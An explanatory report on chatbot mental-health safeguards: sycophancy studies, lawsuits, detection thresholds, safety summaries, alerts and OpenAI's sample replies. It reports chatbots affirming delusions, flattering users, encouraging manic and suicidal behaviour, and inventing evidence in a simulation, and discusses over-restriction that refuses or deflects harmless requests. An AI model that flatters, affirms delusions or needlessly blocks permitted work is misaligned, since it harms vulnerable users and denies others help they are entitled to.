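# Mental health safeguards in chatbots and their effects on user trust and usefulness

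## What the safeguards are and why companies added them

Mental health safeguards in chatbots are changes that a company makes to a chatbot, or to the product around it, to reduce harm to users in distress. They range from a line suggesting a helpline to the removal of a whole model, and since 2025 people have argued over how much worse they make chatbots for everyone else. Users complained that ChatGPT had become less expressive and had lost some of its charm, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025). On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, acknowledged on X that his company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He gave no figures. He also promised to relax the restrictions in most cases,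 as Axios reported in *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*.

A safeguard counts as a restriction when it limits what a user can get, as a refusal does but a reminder to take a break does not. The dispute is mostly about restrictions, because they reach so many people who don't need them. Two weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, sets these estimates beside the total of 800 million weekly users that Altman had recently given. Together, the figures imply that roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, respectively, may be in danger, though both groups are well under 1% of users.

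### Delusion, mania, sycophancy and emotional reliance

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence. It may be persecutory (the neighbours are spying on me), grandiose (I have overturned modern physics) or erotomanic (a stranger is secretly in love with me). Delusions are often part of psychosis, a wider loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations and disorganised thought. The press often uses the phrase "AI psychosis", but Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom without specifying a diagnosis. A chatbot affirms a delusion when it treats the belief as true.

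Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, with little sleep, racing thoughts and inflated confidence, most often in people with bipolar disorder. It is easy to miss in text because it can look like enthusiasm. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of someone who cheerfully says they can drive around the clock because they realised, after two nights without sleep, that they are invincible. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might take this for play and reinforce it by asking curious questions. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour.

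Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It comes partly from training, because developers tune models on people's ratings of replies, and people often rate agreeable replies higher. Sycophancy doesn't have to involve a factual claim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be hoping to hear the opposite, so a chatbot can flatter the user by disagreeing.

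Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone who chats with a bot every evening but still sees friends and gets to work is not emotionally reliant in this sense, even if they are very fond of the bot.

### How agreement strengthens a false belief

It is tempting to think that only a credulous person could be talked into a delusion by a flattering machine. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this with a simulated user who reasons perfectly from the evidence she gets. She is undecided between two claims, say that vaccines are safe (true in the simulation) and that they are dangerous (false), and gives each a probability of 50%. Every round of conversation then has the same steps:

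1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that this is what she will state.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of favouring the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
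4. The user, who takes the chatbot to be impartial, updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

With these settings, each report in favour of the false claim multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at even odds, twelve more reports for the claim than against it raise her confidence to over 99%. As she becomes surer, she states the false claim more often and the chatbot supports it more often, which raises her confidence further.

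The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Almost no user reached 99% confidence in the false claim with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage, so agreeing with the user caused harm beyond that of the inaccuracy.

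Two obvious remedies reduced the rate of delusion in the simulation but did not bring it to zero. The first was to forbid the chatbot to state falsehoods, but a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which true evidence to report. A single piece of evidence favours the false claim 40% of the time, but if the chatbot can choose between two pieces, at least one favours it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The second was to tell users that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor, so a real person with other sources of evidence may well be safer. The simulation does show that a user need not be stupid or ill for the effect to occur.

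Logs of real conversations are consistent with this but don't prove it. Moore's team analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. A language model did most of the labelling, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. But the study had no comparison group of ordinary users, and Cheng's team also found sycophancy in everyday advice, where chatbots across 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did.

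The length of a conversation also seems to matter. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzes over 390,000 messages from the conversations of 19 participants and separates the influence of user and chatbot on each other over time. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. The largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This makes sense because a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so an affirmation in the tenth message is still part of the input at the hundredth. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness, that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges. It said ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

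### From the first reports to the lawsuits of 2026

Early in 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks, according to press reports cited by Chandra and colleagues, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. That spring OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it made the model too agreeable. In June the *New York Times* journalist Kashmir Hill described how ChatGPT could slip into a role-play lasting days or weeks and lead vulnerable users to break with reality. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* (2025) lists other reported cases, which involved violent outbursts, divorces and a fatal encounter with police.

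Some chatbot users also died by suicide, including Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, who had used the companion service Character.AI, and Adam Raine, aged 16, who had used ChatGPT. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals. Chandra and colleagues cite reporting that links serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death suits. These counts depend on who came forward, and they do not show how common such cases are or how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

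On 4 August 2025, OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions and admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). The same month, it made GPT-5 the default model and reported over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than with GPT-4o. On 2 September, it promised parental controls and a system for sending sensitive conversations to other models (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). By the end of October, it had retrained the default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. Altman's promise to loosen the restrictions came while OpenAI was still adding safeguards. Anthropic also added restrictions to its chatbot Claude, and Character.AI announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18.

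Legal pressure still grew. In November 2025, two advocacy groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms ranging from addiction to suicide. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

Although users want fewer restrictions, OpenAI also faces lawsuits from plaintiffs who want more. A California court has combined the mental health cases against the company into one proceeding, which covered 33 suits by December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. On 14 October 2026, eight states also sued. They accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT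 to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and they want courts to order stronger protections, as Xinhua reported in *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The eight complaints are not fully independent, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that they share counsel and large identical passages. OpenAI answered that it already had protections for teenagers and would keep improving them, Levy (2026) wrote in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

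### Five kinds of safeguard

Most of what companies have done falls under five headings.

- Detection means looking for signs of risk in what people write. Suppose a user mentions in one chat that she wants to die, and the next day opens a new chat to ask about doses of a common painkiller. The second question looks harmless by itself. In May 2026 OpenAI, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), described short notes that carry such context from one chat to the next for a limited time.
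- Changed replies come from retraining the model. A user writes that he likes talking to AI more than to real people. In OpenAI's sample answer, the chatbot thanks him, tells him that it is there to add to what people give him and not to replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.
- Model switching relies on a safety router, software that sends a sensitive message to a different model from the one the user chose. Someone chatting with GPT-4o about recipes mentions that her mother has just died, and the next reply may come from GPT-5. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the switch applies message by message.
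- Refusal and referral often come together. If a user asks how to hurt himself, ChatGPT should decline and offer a crisis referral, meaning a reply that directs him to a helpline, a clinician or emergency services: the 988 line in the United States, for instance, or Samaritans in Britain. An open statement that the chatbot will not help is a hard refusal. A soft refusal turns the conversation elsewhere without saying so. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a third course, safe completion, in which the model gives as much help as safety limits allow.
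- Withdrawal removes a model or a version of it. A person opens the app one morning and finds that the chatbot they were used to has gone, as happened with the agreeable update of spring 2025 and later with GPT-4o itself.

Break reminders and parental controls differ somewhat from these safeguards, as does the feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It lets an adult name a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may alert if its software detects a serious risk of self-harm and a human reviewer then agrees.

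### Liking, trust and help

A safeguard can separately affect how useful a chatbot is, how much users enjoy it, and how much they trust it. Altman's phrase "useful/enjoyable" combines the first two. Enjoyment can be measured by users' ratings and, less reliably, by engagement, meaning how often and how long they use the chatbot. Users trust a chatbot if they believe what it tells them and expect the company to deal with them honestly. A chatbot is useful if it leaves them better off, for example with correct information or an appointment with a doctor.

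In August 2025, OpenAI said it would measure whether ChatGPT was useful in the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". In the same post, it treated people coming back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, but people also return to things just because they have become attached to them.

People can like and trust a chatbot more even when it helps them less, if willingness to repair a conflict is a fair measure of help. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship.

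The researchers chose fairly minor and ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and nobody checked which participants later apologised. A companion experiment with 804 people partly addresses the first problem, because it used written scenarios in which a crowd of human readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects on judgment were larger in that experiment, with participants 62% more convinced they were right and 28% less willing to make amends.

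However, a reply that people dislike is not necessarily good for them. If a novelist asks for help with a scene about a suicidal character and gets a helpline number instead, the chatbot has wrongly flagged her as at risk, which is called a false positive. She likes the chatbot less, has reason to trust it less, and hasn't received the help she asked for.

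## Detecting users at risk, and flagging others by mistake

The novelist got a helpline number because the chatbot misclassified her character's despair as her own. Referrals, switches to another model and alerts to relatives all depend on distinguishing a user's own distress from a fictional character's, so an error in detection affects the steps that follow.

OpenAI was late to start looking for users at risk. In early 2025, its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company had already trained the chatbot for the most obvious cases, though. OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had taught its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to answer with sympathy.

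### From one message to weeks of chats

OpenAI now detects signs of risk in ChatGPT in two ways. The chat model is trained to recognise them as it writes a reply, and separate programs monitor the traffic. Many of these programs are classifiers, models that sort content into categories, usually by scoring it. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. The company also uses reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering (*Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI, 2026).

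A classifier for suicidal intent might give "this commute is killing me" a score of 0.02 and "I've written the letters, it's tonight" a score of 0.97. The company chooses a threshold, and the system flags any message that scores above it. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safeguards had failed to block some content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier had underestimated how serious it was, and said it was tuning the thresholds. A lower threshold catches more of these cases but also flags more harmless messages, like the complaint about the commute.

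A single message, like the question about painkiller doses, often isn't enough to tell whether a user is at risk, and delusions and emotional reliance are even harder to spot from one message. The software therefore has to assess each message in the context of the whole conversation, and sometimes of other conversations too.

The response to a flag depends on how serious the danger seems and who is in danger. The model may change its reply, by leaving out a detail or trying to calm the user, or it may add a crisis referral. A classifier can block a finished reply that breaks the safety rules, with stricter blocking for minors and for people who haven't logged in. Some flags go to human reviewers, who can ban an account or have the company alert a parent, a friend or the police. Mistakes are more serious when the company contacts someone else, because a message wrongly warning a user's mother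 about suicide can't be taken back, while an unnecessary helpline number only irritates the user briefly.

### How many users show signs of risk

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates also cover emotional attachment and the share of messages. The numbers of people below are again based on 800 million weekly users, the total that ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) also cites.

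| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups can overlap, since someone can be both suicidal and unusually attached to the chatbot. The total is therefore between 1.2 million people, if each of the largest groups includes everyone in the others, and just under 3 million, if nobody belongs to two. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit indicators, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

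OpenAI called these figures its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially, because small differences in method can greatly change estimates of such rare events. The figures are not counts of diagnoses, and OpenAI gave no margin of error for them.

The number of users has grown since then. OpenAI reported more than 900 million a week in February 2026, and by September it claimed over a billion, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). Newer estimates of the shares are harder to find: the February update had none, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 data in mid-September. With a billion users, the old shares would mean 700,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures are only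 a rough guide, because the chatbot and its users have changed since the shares were estimated.

### Why most flags may be wrong

A detector's precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. A detector that flagged every message would have perfect recall but very low precision. In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

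When few messages show real signs of risk, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its error rate is low. Suppose 100 out of a million messages show real signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 90 messages and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

If 500 messages in the million are real cases, the same detector finds 450 of them and still raises about 1,000 false flags, so its precision rises to about 31%. The improvement comes entirely from the cases being more common. The accuracy figures here are invented, since OpenAI's post gives neither precision nor recall for its detectors. The frequencies are OpenAI's estimates of 100 in a million for messages that indicate psychosis or mania and 500 in a million for suicidal messages.

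A company can require stronger evidence before it flags a message. The last row of the table adds a stricter hypothetical detector, which wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless messages but catches just 60% of real cases.

| Detector | Real cases per million | True flags | False flags | Cases missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90 | about 1,000 | 10 | about 8% |
| Original | 500 | 450 | about 1,000 | 50 | about 31% |
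| Stricter | 100 | 60 | about 100 | 40 | about 38% |

If each message comes from a different person, the stricter detector leads to needless interventions for about 900 fewer people but misses 30 more who may be in danger. Most of its flags are still false positives.

So most users who are restricted may not need to be, even if the detector is well designed. This is consistent with Altman's admission that the restrictions had made ChatGPT worse for many users without mental health problems, but his admission doesn't prove that OpenAI's detectors are this imprecise.

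False flags also add up. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has a 9.5% chance of at least one that week (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). This assumes that the errors are independent, which they surely aren't. A person who asks only about spreadsheets may never trigger a false flag, while a crime writer, a nurse or a bereaved person may trigger them repeatedly. Some users' complaints of being misread are about such repeated flags.

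Mistaken flags can also inflate estimates of prevalence. In the first example, a company that counted its flags would report 1,090 cases per million, almost eleven times the real number. Researchers can correct for this by checking a sample by hand, but OpenAI's post doesn't describe any correction.

### Safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI announced safety summaries, short notes on facts from earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT is supposed to use them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how long it keeps the notes. They are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which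 stores things like a user's job or taste in recipes.

The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They leave out delusions, mania and emotional reliance, although these often develop over weeks and a record of earlier chats might be especially helpful with these. The possible extensions OpenAI mentioned were to biology and cybersecurity.

The company tested the changes on simulated conversations in which the danger became clear only gradually. Within single long conversations, ChatGPT's rate of safe replies improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, the rate for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

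These are substantial gains, but OpenAI didn't report the starting points. If 40% of replies were safe before, a 50% improvement could mean 60% are safe now (a relative increase) or 90% (an increase of 50 percentage points). The test conversations were also deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT now misses a danger in normal use. None of these figures measures false positives.

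OpenAI graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score deserves more attention because a false statement in a note can affect later conversations. If a note records a user's fiction as fact, for example, one false positive may lead to others. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contain a trivial error, or that one in six is badly wrong and the rest are flawless.

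Finally, OpenAI compared replies in everyday chats with and without the summaries and found no meaningful user preference for either. This is evidence against the concern that notes about danger would make a chatbot's replies guarded in every conversation. If the summaries had made everyday replies noticeably colder, users should have preferred the replies without them.

The test provides much weaker evidence about people whom the software has wrongly flagged. If a misleading note gave one user in a thousand a far worse reply and the other 999 saw no difference, the average preference would hardly change. Preference is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since people in Cheng's experiments preferred the chatbot that left them less willing to mend a quarrel. And the test compared replies with and without summaries, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's other restrictions made it less useful.

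### Human review

When software flags an account or conversation for a possible breach of OpenAI's rules, trained staff review it in context. They can see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Users can appeal against a ban.

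OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

A human reviewer is the best protection against false flags like the novelist's in the example above, since someone who reads the whole chat can usually tell a thriller plot from a real plan. But the chatbot changes its reply before anyone reviews the conversation, so reviewers can prevent a mistaken ban or alert but not a mistaken referral.

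Reviewers also can't read everything. If they spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, the work would take 100,000 hours, or about 2,500 people working full time. Checking users flagged by mistake would add to those hours. OpenAI describes its teams as small, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group with millions of messages to review cannot keep up.

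### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's and receive an alert if software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested these alerts around the August 2026 launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a group of settings that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17.

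The Youth AI Safety Institute's test of ChatGPT triggered two parent alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The institute received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. It received none for more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, although testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on them. ChatGPT also omitted more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted.

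OpenAI objected that the tests didn't reflect how the safeguards work. A spokesperson said a link between two accounts can take several hours to become active, and most of the tests may have ended by then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and that none produced a timely alert. Both statements appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story.

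The delay in activation may explain some of the missing alerts, but not all of them if Common Sense Media is right about the older links. The institute suspects that the alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Such a design would send parents fewer false alarms, because repeated signs are better evidence than a single remark, but it would fail a teenager who is already in crisis when she opens an account.

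However, one alert can cover many messages, so the figure of two alerts in 450 prompts does not measure recall. The test also could not measure false alarms, because the testers were all posing as teenagers in trouble.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If software later flags a conversation, the user first sees a message saying that OpenAI may notify her contact and suggesting ways for the user to reach out herself. Reviewers then read the conversation, ideally within an hour, and decide whether to alert the contact. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, reviewers receive a conversation for this purpose only if the user has seen the warning.

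The alert contains only the general reason, that suicide came up in a worrying way, and a request that the contact check in. It includes no details or transcripts of the chat. OpenAI says that an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is going through and that the feature is no substitute for emergency services.

Few people can benefit from ChatGPT's trusted contacts feature if they don't know about it. When NPR looked into it in September 2026, its reporter had never seen ChatGPT mention the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it during set-up. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work by voice, and that in typed chats ChatGPT may recommend it to someone who seems suicidal. The company reported "good adoption"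 but gave no numbers.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought someone very upset might find them harder to follow. In focus groups she and her colleagues held, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts asked for an option like this that they could set up while they were thinking clearly.

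Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful. People who seriously consider suicide often believe they are a burden, and she isn't sure that a chatbot can help them overcome that belief. Those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be the least willing to name a contact, and OpenAI can't alert anyone unless they do.

### The privacy objection

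Detection at this scale requires software to examine conversations that many users consider private, and strangers sometimes read them. In July 2025, Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that a court could require OpenAI to hand over a user's most sensitive chats, and that conversations with an AI should be as private as those with a therapist, as Smith (2025) reported in *Dazed*. He was talking about lawsuits, but the same wish for privacy applies equally to chats read by OpenAI's reviewers.

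OpenAI responds that it limits who sees what. Reviewers have restricted access through secure systems and must keep what they see confidential. Parents get only the information they need to keep their child safe and cannot read the chats. The trusted-contact feature is voluntary, and OpenAI warns users before any review, which gives them a chance to speak to their contact first. These measures help protect users, particularly from embarrassment in front of family and friends.

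ChatGPT's data controls don't let users refuse automated safety monitoring. Turning off memory or personalisation doesn't stop ChatGPT from using safety-relevant context in rare, high-risk situations, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The company may also keep temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. One argument against offering an easy opt-out is that it would appeal most to people trying to hide a plan. But people who dislike the monitoring can still tell the chatbot less, which leaves it with less information to help them and the monitoring software with fewer signs of danger to detect.

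## Training a chatbot not to affirm delusions or encourage dependence

When monitoring software misses a user at risk, the chatbot still replies, and whether the reply makes things worse depends on the model's training. In autumn 2025, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to stop agreeing with delusions and to stop encouraging people to rely on it instead of friends and family. A company can raise a classifier's threshold when users complain, but trained behavior has no such setting. It can appear in any conversation that resembles the training examples, including conversations with people who are well.

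### From a list of harms to a retrained model

OpenAI describes the work in five steps:

1. The company maps the types of harm. It began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It left out depression as a separate topic, since its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases.
2. It measures how often the harms occur, using real conversations, user research and tests. As the conversations are so rare, many tests use difficult cases that the company picks because the model is likely to fail them.
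3. Outside experts in mental health and safety review the definitions and policies.
4. The company retrains the model and changes the product around it.
5. It measures again, and repeats the work where the results fall short.

OpenAI writes guides, which it calls taxonomies, that classify sensitive conversations and describe desired and undesired replies. The mental health taxonomy covers isolated delusions as well as full psychosis. The emotional reliance taxonomy distinguishes such reliance from healthy use.

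OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, illustrates such guidance with a sample user who believes that newscasters can read his thoughts. If he seems calm, OpenAI wants the model to reply by gently exploring the idea with him. If he adds that it is starting to stress him, OpenAI marks the identical reply as having "minor issues" because it does not respond to his distress.

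The clinicians came from a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts, analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of replies from different models, or advised on the general approach. They sometimes disagreed about which reply was best. OpenAI put the retrained model into ChatGPT on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and later estimated that the share of replies falling short of its taxonomies had dropped by 65% to 80%.

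That estimate concerns people who show signs of trouble. OpenAI reports no test of how the new model answers people who only sound as if they are in trouble, though these people get the same kind of reply. OpenAI has since extended its tests from emergencies to more ordinary conversations, such as those about stress and difficult relationships, in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

### A reply to someone who thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts

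OpenAI published two sample replies from the retrained model. The longer one responds to a user who, after many earlier messages, writes that a vessel hovered over their house and that planes and jets are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The user begs for help.

Suppose a woman who lives under a new flight path gets the same answer from ChatGPT after typing, "These planes are stealing my thoughts, I can't finish a sentence, help." She means that the noise is ruining her concentration.

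ChatGPT begins by thanking the user for describing their feelings and says it wants to take this seriously because they are clearly scared. This shows concern without endorsing the user's belief about the aircraft, which may make a frightened person more willing to keep reading. The woman under the flight path would find this opening only a little solemn.

ChatGPT then denies only what is impossible: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It does not dispute that something was in the sky, and even grants that it may still feel unexplained, so the user can give up the belief about their thoughts without admitting that they imagined the planes. To the woman, the denial would sound absurdly literal. ChatGPT also tells the user that feeling targeted doesn't mean they are being targeted, which is riskier because some people really are being watched, for instance by a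 former partner with a drone. They would get the same dismissal that they may already have had from others.

In the grounding steps that follow, the user names five things they can see, four they can touch and three sounds they can hear, breathes in for four seconds and out for six, and puts their feet firmly on the floor. These exercises shift attention from frightening thoughts to the senses, and slower breathing can ease panic. They don't require the user to agree about what is true, so they may help even if the user rejects the denial. The woman under the flight path, who wanted advice on earplugs or a letter to the airport, would probably find them patronising.

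ChatGPT then explains that brains look for patterns when something is confusing or scary, and that this doesn't make the user "crazy". This is meant to spare the user shame and to avoid giving a diagnosis, which OpenAI's rules forbid. But the explanation may be too mild. The belief that an outside force is inserting thoughts is a well-known symptom of psychosis, but ChatGPT attributes it to stress and an overloaded brain. It suggests contacting a mental health professional, a trusted friend or relative, the 988 line, and a doctor "if these thoughts keep scaring you". Someone with a first episode of psychosis should see a doctor even if the thoughts stop being scary.

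Finally, ChatGPT says "Let's keep talking" and asks which part feels most frightening. A person in a panic at night may have nobody else to talk to, and ending the chat could feel like another rejection. But the question prompts them to describe the aircraft again in an already long conversation, and OpenAI had found its safeguards less reliable in long conversations.

The reply is over 350 words long, with several headings and lists. That is a lot to read for somebody who has just written "help me help me". The length also makes a mistaken reply more tiresome, because the woman has to scroll through a page of concern to find that none of it is about noise.

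### A reply to someone who prefers AI to people

The shorter sample is OpenAI's reply to the user who likes talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT says that it is there to add to human company, not replace it, that real people can surprise and challenge the user, and that the user deserves connection with others too.

The closing question, about what makes talking to ChatGPT easier, is probably the best part of the reply. If the user answers that people interrupt, or that they are ashamed of a stammer, ChatGPT has something specific to help with. But the reply also offers to be there "anytime", and constant availability is one reason a chatbot is easier to rely on than a friend.

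A user who sees friends every day and only meant to pay a compliment gets a short lecture on friendship. Someone who is housebound or caring for a sick parent may take it worse, because they already value company but cannot get out to see people. ChatGPT could have asked about the user's life before deciding whether to give advice.

The 2025 Model Spec includes an example of a gentler response. A user says they are developing romantic feelings for the chatbot and asks whether that is okay. In the desired reply, ChatGPT says such closeness is natural, and that it is okay if it doesn't affect their real relationships or make them withdraw from what matters. This tells the user what the risk is and lets them judge whether it applies. OpenAI rules out a reply in which the chatbot claims a special connection and says it sees the user in a way nobody else could.

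### Safe completion

Instead of refusing a request outright, a chatbot can use safe completion, which limits what the answer contains. According to OpenAI, this may mean giving a partial or general answer in place of unsafe detail. For example, if a user asks for the largest safe dose of a painkiller, a chatbot that refuses would decline to discuss doses. With safe completion, the answer might include the limit printed on the packet, why exceeding it is dangerous and what to do after an overdose, but leave out the lethal amount.

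This scheme suits delusions less well, because the user often wants agreement rather than information, and the agreement is the unsafe part of the answer. In the Model Spec's example, a stressed user asks ChatGPT to list reasons why newscasters might be targeting him. ChatGPT should give none, but it should still sympathise, say that such experiences can be a symptom of stress, and suggest talking to a clinician or someone he trusts.

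In another example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels closer to universal truths and wants the cheapest direct flight to Iceland tomorrow. The desired reply lists no flights and doesn't say that ChatGPT won't look for any. It notes the lack of sleep and the possibly impulsive decision, and recommends resting and talking to a professional or a loved one. This is much closer to a soft refusal than to the most helpful safe reply. ChatGPT could have looked up flights for next week or tickets with free cancellation, and told the user why.

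The silence matters for trust because the would-be traveller has to guess whether ChatGPT failed to understand him or decided that he shouldn't go. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI tells the model not to mislead users by quietly applying higher-ranking rules. The traveller isn't exactly misled, since he can see that there are no flights, but he isn't told why.

### Correct the belief, or explore it first?

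OpenAI published the aircraft reply and the revised Model Spec on the same day, but ChatGPT denies the frightened user's belief outright only in the aircraft reply. In the Spec's example, it tells the stressed viewer just that it can't say why the newscasters would be singling him out, which he could read as accepting that they are.

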